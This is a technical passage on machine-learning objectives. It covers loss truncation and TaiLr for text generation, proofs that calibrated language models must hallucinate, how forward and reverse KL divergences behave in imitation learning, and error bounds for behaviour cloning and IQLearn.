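Kang and Hashimoto square the first step and replace one of the distances by its maximum of 1, which gives the looser form that they state as their main result:

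$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q)+2c+c^2.$$

Excluding the records of the rare action from the 2% example leaves a $p_t$ in which people always take the common action. The unsquared bound is then 0.021 for model 1, almost exactly its true distance, and 0.35 for model 2. The squared bound is 0.20 for model 1 and 0.39 for model 2. Both bounds rank the models correctly.

The bound holds for any choice of dropped records, but trying every subset is infeasible, so Kang and Hashimoto drop the records with the highest log loss. Forward KL from the kept records to the model equals their log loss minus their entropy. The entropy of text cannot be negative, so the log loss is an upper limit on that KL. For any given model, dropping the records with the highest losses makes this limit as low as possible.

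The loss truncation algorithm begins with ordinary training on all the data, for 100,000 steps in the headline experiment. It then keeps a histogram of the losses on the last 10,000 examples and finds the threshold that a fraction $c$ of them exceed. For another 100,000 steps, it skips the update for every example whose loss is above the threshold, which it re-estimates after every 10,000 examples. The ordinary phase comes first because early losses do not separate good examples from bad ones. It also lets the model learn fluent English from headlines that the algorithm later skips.

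The experiment used $c=0.6$, which on the paper's definition of $c$ means dropping 60% of the headlines, but only about 35% of all the headlines required new facts. Even if the rule had caught all of these, it would also have dropped 25 sound headlines in every hundred, or 38% of the sound ones. The theoretical guarantee is also uninformative at this setting, since $2c+c^2$ is 1.56 and a squared total variation distance can never exceed 1. The squared bound can be informative only when $c$ is below about 0.41, so the justification for dropping 60% of the headlines has to come from the experiments.

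### What truncation and rejection sampling each achieved

The main score was HUSE, which *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) had introduced a year earlier. HUSE is twice the error rate of a classifier that tries to separate generated headlines from human ones, so it runs from 0 (always distinguishable) to 1 (indistinguishable). For each headline, the classifier uses crowd workers' rating of how typical it is and the probability the model assigns to it, adjusted for length. The probability is necessary because people who read headlines one at a time cannot notice that a model writes only a few safe kinds. A quality score uses the ratings alone, and a diversity score, equal to 1 plus HUSE minus quality, falls when adding the model's probabilities makes the classifier more accurate.

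The decoding methods in the table below differ in how they generate text from a trained model. Top-k sampling draws each token from the $k$ most probable ones, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. Beam search looks for a headline with a high overall probability. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable tokens even more probable. Rejection sampling, as Kang and Hashimoto use the term, draws a batch of headlines and picks one at random from the 10% that are most probable under the model.

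| Training | Decoding | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Plain sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Loss truncation | Plain sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Log loss | Top-k, k = 100 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Log loss | Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Log loss | Beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Loss truncation | Rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Log loss | Temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |

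The last row comes from the earlier experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues, which used a similar model and data. The other rows come from Kang and Hashimoto.

The first two rows show the effect of truncation alone. It raised quality by 0.12 and lowered diversity by 0.10, and HUSE rose by 0.03. That rise is no larger than the likely noise. By a rough calculation, each HUSE score has a standard error of about 0.04 with 312 human and 312 generated headlines. For plain sampling, Hashimoto and colleagues had measured a HUSE of 0.53, and Kang and Hashimoto measured 0.55. The improvement in quality is harder to attribute to chance.

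Rejection sampling had a much larger effect, but it is a decoding method that works with any trained model. Combined with truncation, it reached a quality score of 0.92 but lost nearly all diversity. An ordinary model at a temperature of 0.7 also scored 0.92 for quality, with a diversity of 0.34. The two quality scores come from different groups of raters, but they give no reason to think that truncation was needed to reach that quality.

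Kang and Hashimoto also asked crowd workers to sort headlines into five categories by how much of their information the article contained. Plain sampling from the ordinary model averaged 2.96, and one of its headlines was about an earthquake when the story was about floods in southern Africa. Truncation with rejection sampling averaged 3.79. Human headlines averaged 3.63, because many of them contain facts from elsewhere. The model's higher score shows that its headlines stayed closer to the article, but not that they were more accurate.

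The crowd workers didn't rate truncation or rejection sampling alone, so their ratings don't show how much each contributed to the gain of 0.83. Beam search on the ordinary model, which requires no change to training, scored 3.51, achieving 0.55 of that gain. Top-p sampling with $p$ at 0.4, a setting chosen to make its output about as varied as that of rejection sampling, scored 3.42. Truncation may have improved factual accuracy, perhaps by about 0.3, but these comparisons don't establish that it did.

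### Correct examples with a high loss

A high loss shows only that the model gave a text low probability. Kang and Hashimoto's examples of headlines that require invented facts include "Milk on Her Lip Shalala Raises Eyebrows", from a story about the American official Donna Shalala wearing a milk moustache to promote public health. The headline is also a good joke, and a filter based on loss cannot distinguish a joke from an unsupported detail, such as a weekday that the article doesn't mention.

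A more systematic problem is that a long text's total loss can exceed the cut-off even if every sentence in it is ordinary, because losses add up over tokens. Ji and colleagues compared truncation with ordinary maximum likelihood on three tasks. Truncation raised ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the human headline, from 35.70 to 35.85 on Gigaword headlines, and raised the BLEU overlap score from 34.27 to 34.48 on German–English translation. But on stories written in response to a title, it lowered Mauve, a measure of how closely the distribution of generated text resembles that of human text, from 56.4 to 45.4, and the model repeated itself more. Ji and colleagues explain that truncation had discarded the long stories, so the model wrote stories that were too short.

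Their own method, TaiLr, keeps every example and reduces the weight of individual tokens. If the model gives the observed token a probability $q$, its log loss gets the weight

$$w=\frac{q}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,q},$$

with a lower limit to keep training from stalling early on. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary maximum likelihood, and setting it to 1 gives the gradient of the loss $1-q$. In between, $\gamma$ is roughly the probability at which a token loses half its weight. In the Microsoft headline, TaiLr would mostly ignore the word "Thursday" and still learn from the rest.

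TaiLr had the best scores on all three tasks, with a Mauve of 64.6 on stories and a ROUGE-L of 36.24 on headlines. The best value of $\gamma$ was about 0.1 for translation and about 0.00001 for stories. A token with a probability of 1% therefore keeps about 9% of its weight in translation and nearly all of it in stories. When a text has many good continuations, nearly every one is improbable, so a method that ignored all improbable tokens would have little to learn from.

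None of these scores measures how often the model invents facts. Ji and colleagues also ran a test in which another language model generated the training data, so there were no flawed records to ignore. TaiLr still produced more plausible text than maximum likelihood and covered held-out data equally well. Some of its benefit must therefore come from something other than robustness to bad examples, such as a better compromise when the model cannot fit the data exactly. TaiLr also reduces the weight of a correct but unfamiliar name as much as it does for a wrong name with the same probability.

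### True facts that appear only once

A headline can be compared with its article. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a system could filter out errors of this kind by checking its output against the source, so they see no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur. Their theorem concerns a model that states facts about the world without a source text. It implies that maximum likelihood leads to false statements even when every training record is true.

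The theorem relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. In a collection where each record states one fact, the share of records whose fact occurs exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next record will state a fact not yet in the collection. This works because a record removed at random can stand in for the next one to arrive, and its fact is new to the remaining collection exactly when it occurred only once in the whole.

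Kalai and Vempala combine this estimate with calibration. A model is calibrated in their sense if, among all the statements to which it gives some probability $z$, the average frequency in real text is also $z$. The argument then runs in three steps. If 20% of facts occur once, about 20% of future statements will be new. A calibrated model therefore has to give unseen statements a total probability of about 20%. And since it cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Their simplest bound holds for at least 99% of training sets of $n$ documents:

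$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{share seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, so no general lower bound on hallucination can be much higher than that share. Their model repeats training facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It would be useless as a language model, but it is enough for the proof.

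The proof heavily idealises the data by assuming that each document contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, and the world does not change. Its most important assumption is that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is plausible for statements about what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, but false for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala exclude such systematic facts, and accept that a model might hallucinate less about people whose lunches are predictable. They also expect most books and articles to appear several times in a large corpus, so the theorem does not explain why models invent references. They suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause.

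### The 2025 account

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, which nobody can infer from the answers to other questions. The training data contain either that answer or "I don't know". Let $s$ be the number of questions that occur exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

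$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

The change matters for birthdays because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. This makes the third term of the 2024 bound about 0.82, which leaves almost nothing of the bound. The corresponding term in the new bound is 0.005. If 20% of a hundred million examples are birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

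Kalai and colleagues (2025) also explain why training on log loss should make $\delta$ small. A model can be adjusted by multiplying the probability of every answer above a certain threshold by a common factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. If the total probability the model gives the answers above the threshold differs from their frequency in the data, some such factor lowers the log loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the factor equals that difference, and its absolute value is $\delta$, so $\delta$ is zero at a minimum of the loss, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

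They reject the popular conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. A program that uses a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, though it predicts text very poorly. The bound applies to models that only imitate their training text, and later training can trade calibration for accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this later training falls short partly because of how developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model raises its expected score by guessing a birthday, even with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. They propose telling the model that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This rule scores answers instead of forecasts, and guessing raises the expected score only if the model's chance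 of being right exceeds $t$. With $t$ at 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses nine points.

### Whether calibration is to blame, and what filtering would do

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid Kalai and Vempala's 2024 result by giving up calibration. They find that the answer depends on a simpler quantity, innovation, which is the total probability that the model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, calibration with many facts missing from the data implies innovation, and innovation makes hallucination very likely. An uncalibrated model therefore avoids the result only if it produces fewer new statements. Das and Srivastava also prove, under fewer assumptions, lower bounds that do not weaken as the corpus grows, so more data alone does not prevent hallucination in a model that continues to produce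 new statements.

This result depends even more clearly on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. A model also innovates when it works out a new theorem, or correctly infers that a person who works in Oslo probably lives near it. Das and Srivastava stress that the framework defines truth only as membership in the source distribution. Their theorem applies when a model has no basis for inferring which unseen statements are true, but most useful text allows such inferences.

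The theory partly supports filtering out high-loss text. Facts that occur once tend to have a high loss, so a filter would remove many of them. If it removed all the birthdays that occur once, a model that fitted the remaining text would probably produce few new ones. Measured against the original text, the model would be miscalibrated by roughly the share that the filter removed, and the bound would no longer imply that it must hallucinate. But the model would also lose a true fact with each record removed, and it would still have to respond when a user asked for one of the missing birthdays. Replacing the dates with "I don't know" would give it a response to those questions, and such answers do not count towards $s$ in the 2025 bound.

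These are predictions from idealised models, and the experimental evidence is less direct. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns found in simulations that the novelty of the training set drives hallucination as Kalai and Vempala predicted. For fine-tuning, Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, in which training on new information at first reduced hallucination and later increased it. If that pattern is general, stopping training earlier could avoid some of the increase without discarding the unfamiliar facts.

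## Demonstrations that show several ways to do a task

People often have more than one good way to do a task. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. Both choices are safe and the driver makes no mistakes, but a model fitted to the recordings by maximum likelihood can learn to drive into the obstacle.

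### Averaging between left and right

Suppose the obstacle is at 0, half the drivers steer to −1, and half steer to +1. If the model describes steering with a single normal curve, maximum likelihood gives the curve the mean and standard deviation of the data, which are 0 and 1. A car that draws its steering from this curve comes within 0.5 of the obstacle about 38% of the time, although none of the drivers did.

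In the version by Ke and colleagues, the designer fixes the curve's standard deviation in advance. The log loss then depends only on the squared distance of the demonstrated actions from the mean, so the best mean is still 0. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the car comes within 0.5 of the obstacle about 99% of the time. If it always takes its most probable action, it crashes on every run.

A mixture of two normal curves removes the fault without any change to the loss. For the comparison below, suppose that the drivers on each side vary a little, with a standard deviation of 0.2. (If they all steered identically, the curves in the mixture could shrink to spikes and the likelihood would grow without limit.)

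| Model | Log loss | Reverse KL | Within 0.5 of the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curve, centred on the obstacle | 1.44 | 3.7 | 38% |
| One curve, on the right only | 24.8 | 0.69 | 0.6% |
| Two curves, one on each side | 0.50 | 0 | 0.6% |

Maximum likelihood selects the central curve if the model can have only one curve, and the correct mixture if it can have two. The crash therefore requires both log loss and a model that cannot represent two options. The right-hand curve has such a high log loss because the drivers who steer left are ten standard deviations from its mean, and each adds about 50 nats. Reverse KL is much lower for the right-hand curve than for the central one.

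A car that samples its actions from the right-hand curve drives as safely as the people do. Using the curve to predict other cars would be dangerous, though, because it assigns almost no probability to what half of all drivers do.

### A family of divergences

Forward and reverse KL both belong to a family called f-divergences. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of a behaviour $x$ among the demonstrators and under the learner, and let $u(x)=p(x)/q(x)$ be their ratio. Each member of the family takes a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and averages its value at this ratio over what the learner does:

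$$D_f=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,f\big(u(x)\big).$$

Ke and colleagues used this family to compare methods of imitation. Behaviour cloning minimises forward KL. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed in 2016, trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrators', and uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to fool it. If the discriminator is ideal, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and always finite. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) showed in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* that AIRL, a close relative of GAIL with a different reward, minimises reverse KL.

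The two middle columns below follow from the definition of the divergence. They give the amount a behaviour adds to it if only the demonstrators or only the model ever produces that behaviour.

| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Only people do it, with frequency $p$ | Only the learner does it, with frequency $q$ | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $u\ln u$ | infinite | 0 | Behaviour cloning |
| Reverse KL | $-\ln u$ | 0 | infinite | AIRL |
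| Jensen–Shannon | $u\ln u-(u+1)\ln\frac{u+1}{2}$ | $0.69\,p$ | $0.69\,q$ | GAIL |
| Total variation | half the distance of $u$ from 1 | $0.5\,p$ | $0.5\,q$ | DAgger (an upper bound) |

DAgger, a method from 2011, needs an expert who is available during training. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the enlarged data set. Ke and colleagues classify DAgger under total variation because of a bound. The total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over trajectories is at most the number of steps times the average distance between their action distributions in the situations the learner visits.

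Ghasemipour and colleagues describe DAgger as minimising the same forward KL as behaviour cloning, but averaged over a different set of situations. This description is more useful for the obstacle example because it shows that DAgger changes only the situations the learner trains on. A learner that fits a single normal distribution would still average the expert's actions and steer towards the middle.

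### Experiments with reverse KL

To find out which policy minimises each divergence, Ke and colleagues built problems small enough to check every policy. In one, the expert picks action a or b with equal probability and never picks c. The learner has three possible policies: A always picks a, B always picks b, and M picks a and b with probability $\varepsilon$ each and c otherwise.

Forward KL is infinite for A and B, because each leaves out something the expert does. For M it is $-\ln 2\varepsilon$. Minimising forward KL therefore selects M even when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, which means M picks the wrong action, c, 90% of the time. Reverse KL is only 0.69 nats for A and very large for M, because the expert never takes c. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, calculated from its definition, is lower for M than for A only when M picks c less than half the time. Calculations by Ke and colleagues agree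 with this ordering. Forward KL strongly favoured M, reverse KL favoured A except at high $\varepsilon$, and Jensen–Shannon fell between them.

A three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square gave a similar result. The expert sometimes went round the centre on one side and sometimes on the other. The best policy under reverse KL took one side, while the best policies under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon interpolated between the two routes. In both problems, the learner could not copy the expert exactly, so the results show how imperfect policies rank under each divergence.

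Ke and colleagues also trained simulated robots, but this experiment didn't test their main claim, because they generated the demonstrations with a policy that had only one way of moving. Training got stuck until they mixed in some of the task's true reward, which an imitator would not normally have, with a weight of 0.2. Under these conditions, the reverse-KL method earned more reward than GAIL on three robots and about the same on three others.

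Reverse KL is also hard to estimate. Ke and colleagues had only samples from the expert, so they trained a discriminator to estimate the divergence, which gives a lower bound. They lowered this bound further by comparing average behaviour per step instead of whole trajectories. A policy that makes the bound small may still have a large divergence. For reverse KL, the discriminator also has to learn an unbounded function, which may take exponentially many samples. For some tasks, Ke and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of keeping the likelihood term and adding a penalty for things the expert is known to avoid, such as hitting obstacles.

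*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) explains that adversarial training is unstable because the discriminator's reward is valid only for the current policy, so a large policy update can make it misleading. Arenz and Neumann derived an upper bound on reverse KL and showed that AIRL already optimises it. Optimising this bound guarantees improvement even after a large policy update, if the discriminator is optimal. AIRL's inventors had justified it through maximum likelihood, but Arenz and Neumann found that AIRL's gradient equals the maximum likelihood gradient only after training has converged on a perfect match.

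### Does the direction of KL explain the advantage of adversarial methods?

With few demonstrations, GAIL and AIRL control simulated robots much better than behaviour cloning does. Ghasemipour and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that these adversarial methods use divergences that are more mode-seeking than forward KL. The second is that they also compare the states that the learner and the expert reach, while behaviour cloning compares only their actions in the expert's states.

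To separate these explanations, they designed FAIRL, which uses forward KL but also matches states. Write $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ for the distributions of states and actions under the expert's policy $\pi_E$ and the learner's policy $\pi$. The forward KL between them splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_E(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_E(s)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big).$$

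Behaviour cloning minimises only the last term, whereas FAIRL minimises the sum. FAIRL requires a one-line change to AIRL. If $h$ is the discriminator's estimate of $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, AIRL rewards the policy with $h$ and FAIRL with $-h\,e^h$.

The experiment used four simulated walking or running robots and 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Ghasemipour and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, as earlier work had done, and trained each method three times. The table gives average returns after training on 32 demonstrations, when the robot was tested by always taking its most probable action.

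| Robot | Behaviour cloning | AIRL (reverse KL) | FAIRL (forward KL) | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 872 | 8,347 | 8,302 | 8,418 |
| Ant | 147 | 5,984 | 6,365 | 6,978 |
| Walker | 726 | 4,433 | 4,807 | 4,874 |
| Hopper | 2,253 | 3,425 | 3,428 | 3,460 |

With four demonstrations, FAIRL scored 6,607 on Ant and AIRL scored 6,024, while behaviour cloning scored 82. Since FAIRL also uses forward KL, the direction of the KL divergence cannot explain behaviour cloning's poor results. DAgger's scores support the same conclusion, because DAgger keeps the forward KL between actions but trains on the states the learner visits.

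The direction of the KL divergence may still matter. When the robots drew their actions at random from the learned policy, FAIRL beat AIRL in all twelve comparisons, but Ghasemipour and colleagues found that either method could win with enough tuning. They concluded that their results neither supported nor rejected the mode-seeking explanation, and that a proper test would need demonstrations with several modes.

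The experiment also does not control for access to the simulator. AIRL, FAIRL and DAgger all let the learner practise there, because they depend on which states it reaches, whereas behaviour cloning used only the recordings. A car maker that cannot run an untrained policy on the road would need another way to let it practise, such as a simulator, to get the advantage shown in the table.

### Forecasting human drivers

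A program that predicts where other cars will go needs to cover every plausible route, but it should not predict that cars will drive through walls. R2P2, a forecasting method that Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza published in 2018, therefore combines both directions. Ke and colleagues classify its objective as a symmetric cross-entropy, which has the form

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\log q(x)\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\log \tilde p(x).$$

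The first term is the ordinary log loss on the paths people drove. The second is large if the model generates paths that people would be unlikely to drive. The true distribution $p$ is unknown, so R2P2 learns an approximation $\tilde p$ for this term. Increasing the weight $\beta$ favours plausibility over diversity in the generated paths.

Combining the two directions of KL divergence does not fix a model that is too simple. In the obstacle example, with $\tilde p$ exactly right and $\beta$ equal to 1, the best single normal curve is still centred on the obstacle, with a standard deviation of 0.82. Its samples fall within 0.5 of the obstacle about 46% of the time, more often than under log loss alone. The second term narrows the curve by penalising very wide swerves, but it isn't strong enough to push the curve to one side. R2P2 avoids this problem with a flexible model of paths that can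 branch.

Waymo kept the maximum likelihood loss and changed the model in two well-known forecasting systems. MultiPath, from 2019, predicts a mixture of normal distributions around a set of candidate paths. MotionLM, from 2023, turns movement into a sequence of discrete tokens and predicts them as a language model predicts text. Both can give substantial probability to paths to the left and right of an obstacle, with little in between.

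### Policies that can represent several options

Robot controllers can now also represent several ways to do a task. A tokenised policy divides the range of each action into bins and gives each bin a probability. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, so different noise can lead to different sides of the obstacle. Flow-based policies also turn noise into an action, but use a learned velocity. Both kinds of policy usually minimise a squared error, but they don't average left and right as the single normal curve does, because each correction depends on the partly refined action.

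With such a policy, reverse KL need not pick one option either. Ghasemipour and colleagues used reverse KL to train a neural network to move a simulated point so that the places it visited followed a given target distribution. The network learned to match complicated targets with several modes. This agrees with the earlier result from Zhang and colleagues, whose network trained on reverse KL covered seven clusters. These results suggest that the choice of divergence matters less for such policies than for single normal curves. However, they are not a direct comparison on human demonstrations, and *Revisiting Generative Policies* warns that the direction of KL can still affect highly expressive models.

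A model that can represent several possible actions at each step can still fail if it lacks information that the people had. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of an expert whose choices depend on the whole history while the model receives only the current state. Suppose drivers decide early which way to go and then make ten adjustments of 0.1 in that direction. If the model receives neither its earlier adjustments nor the small shifts they cause, it correctly learns that left and right are equally likely at each step. It then draws a new direction at each step, and about 89% of its runs end within 0.5 of the obstacle. To avoid this, the model could take its past actions as input or choose all ten adjustments at once.

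### Errors over long sequences

A mistake can also take an imitator into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes more mistakes. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell bounded how much reward this can lose. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and let $L$ be the share of the expert's steps on which the imitator would choose a different action. If a task has $H$ steps and a total reward between 0 and $R$, the imitator's expected reward is at most about $RHL$ below the expert's. If each step earns up to one point, $R$ equals $H$, so for a given $L$ the bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

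If a car goes wrong on one step in 10,000 and earns no points after that, it loses an average of about 0.5 points on a 100-step task and about 48 on a 1,000-step task, nearly a hundred times as much.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning with log loss can avoid this growth. The table compares the guarantees, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $M$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ is the probability that a guarantee fails. All four guarantees assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates.

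| Method | Expert | Shortfall in reward, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning that counts wrong actions | Deterministic | $RH\log(M/\delta)/n$ |
| DAgger | Deterministic and available for questions | $\mu H\log M/n$ |
| Cloning with log loss | Deterministic | $R\log(M/\delta)/n$ |
| Cloning with log loss | Random | $\sqrt{\sigma^2\log(M/\delta)/n}+R\log n\,\log(M/\delta)/n$ |

In DAgger's bound, $\mu$ is the most points that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. It is small if a wrong action only makes a car drift slightly in its lane, and large if it can send the car off a cliff. When each step is worth one point, DAgger improves on the quadratic bound only if $\mu$ is small.

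The guarantee for log loss has no $H$ in it. With the exact constants from Foster and colleagues' result, the shortfall is at most 8.5% of $R$ for a deterministic expert, a thousand candidates, a thousand demonstrations and 95% confidence, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. The general guarantee for maximum likelihood described earlier gives a bound of about 14%. With ten thousand demonstrations, the bounds fall to about 0.85% and 4.4%, so the ratio between them grows with more data.

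The proof compares whole trajectories. Until the learner first disagrees with a deterministic expert, both have visited the same states. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, so later errors in unfamiliar states cannot increase it. Even if the learner earns nothing after its first mistake, the shortfall is at most $R$ times that probability. Log loss controls this probability because, summed over the steps, it equals the negative log probability of the whole demonstration.

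The guarantee is independent of $H$ only under two further conditions. First, the total reward $R$ must not grow with the length of the task. If each step can earn a point, the guarantee grows linearly with $H$, which is still better than quadratically. Second, the number of candidate policies must not grow too quickly with the length of the task. This is plausible when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. If the policy learns a separate rule for each step, $\log M$ grows with $H$, and the quadratic dependence returns when every step earns reward. In that case, DAgger can do better than behaviour cloning.

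Human demonstrators usually correspond to the last row of the table. The term $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect their expected reward. It is at most $R^2$, so the guarantee still doesn't depend on length if $R$ is fixed. But the error now falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, even when the learner can query the expert. This growth is only linear if no single action changes the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount.

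Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider. The gap between imitator and expert stayed about the same or shrank as the task got longer. The theory predicts this when rewards are rescaled to a fixed total, as they were here. The gap grew with length on a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert network, which had to become more complex to handle longer strings. In every experiment the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so an exact copy was possible, which isn't guaranteed when a network imitates people.

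### When no candidate matches the expert

If the expert's policy is not among the candidates, the guarantee for cloning depends on how one measures the misfit. Foster and colleagues prove that log-loss cloning still has a guarantee without $H$ if the expert is deterministic and some candidate is close to it in $\chi^2$ divergence. This measure takes the ratio of the expert's probability to the candidate's, averages it over the expert's behaviour, and subtracts 1. Like forward KL, it is infinite if the candidate gives zero probability to something the expert does, so the condition excludes the mistakes that log loss penalizes most.

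Rohatgi and colleagues start from squared Hellinger distance instead, which stays small if a candidate fails only on rare behaviour. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be that distance for the best candidate. As before, $W$ is the largest factor by which any candidate understates the expert's probability for an action. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the squared distance of the policy selected by log loss is then at most about

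$$\frac{\log(M/\delta)+\log W\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{H\log W}{\delta}\,\varepsilon^2.$$

More demonstrations reduce the fraction on the left but not the term that contains $\varepsilon^2$. For a task of 100 steps and a $W$ of 1,000, $H\log W$ is about 690. A misfit of 0.001 in the best candidate could therefore become 0.69 in the selected one, even before the division by $\delta$, on a scale with a maximum of 2. This is an upper limit, but Rohatgi and colleagues also construct cases in which the misfit does grow with the length of the task.

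To remove the division by $\delta$, a developer can train a policy on each of several parts of the data and use the remaining data to choose between the policies. The bounded estimator described earlier can be used for this choice, since it is easy to compute for a handful of policies.

The other improvement removes $W$ by mixing a little of the expert's own probability into the model's probability during training:

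$$\log\big((1-\lambda)\,\pi(a|s)+\lambda\,\pi_E(a|s)\big).$$

This works like the lapse term in models of perception, but it requires the expert's probabilities. A developer has these when training a small model to imitate a larger one, but not when training a model to imitate people.

Neither improvement removes the factor $H$. No method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid it in general, which Rohatgi and colleagues prove for policies that learn separate rules for each step. They also study a simple kind of language model with fixed features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm of any kind can reduce the factor to a constant for these models, or even to certain functions that grow more slowly than every power of $H$. The result does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt H$. If there are only two possible tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide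 the factor by any fixed number, though this takes more computation.

### Inverse reinforcement learning for language

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning for text, so researchers have tried replacing it with methods that match states. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) compared supervised fine-tuning with GAIL and IQLearn. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward that would explain the demonstrations and trains a policy to maximise it. Here the state $s$ is the text so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and $s'$ is the text with that token added.

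Wulfmeier and colleagues rewrote IQLearn as log loss plus a penalty:

$$-\log\pi(a|s)+\lambda\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a|s)-\gamma\,v(s')\big)^2.$$

The value $v(s)$ is a learned estimate of the reward still to come, and $\gamma$ discounts later reward. The penalty connects each token's probability to the change in value that the token causes, so later parts of the answer influence how the model learns earlier ones. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary maximum likelihood. The method can learn from the example answers alone, without generating text during training.

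The experiments used Google's T5 and PaLM 2 models on mathematics problems, summaries and translation. IQLearn improved task scores slightly. It had a larger effect on diversity, which Wulfmeier and colleagues measured by how little a model's answers overlapped. Adding a bonus for randomness to maximum likelihood also made answers more varied but sharply reduced their quality. When the training set for summaries was small, maximum likelihood overfitted and IQLearn did not. The gains were larger for data sets with long answers, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

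These results don't support a switch to a mode-seeking objective. IQLearn's answers were more diverse than those from log loss, even though log loss is supposed to cover every way of doing the task. A language model's softmax can already represent many possible next tokens, so the benefit probably comes from how IQLearn's penalty links one step to the next. GAIL, which does use a different divergence, was harder to train. It needed initial training with maximum likelihood and extra loss terms, and Wulfmeier and colleagues found it very difficult to stabilise on PaLM 2.

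When IQLearn also trained on text that the model had generated, diversity improved further but accuracy hardly changed. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a language model cannot take back a token. A driver who drifts can learn through practice to steer back into the lane, but a wrong word stays in the text. Another research group has added a "backspace" action that lets the model undo its choices.

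Training time depends on the size of the model and on whether it generates text as it trains. For the smallest T5 model, one update took 196 milliseconds with IQLearn and 189 with maximum likelihood. For the largest, it took 1,355 and 1,031 milliseconds, respectively. Generating a batch of text took the largest model another 1,823 milliseconds.

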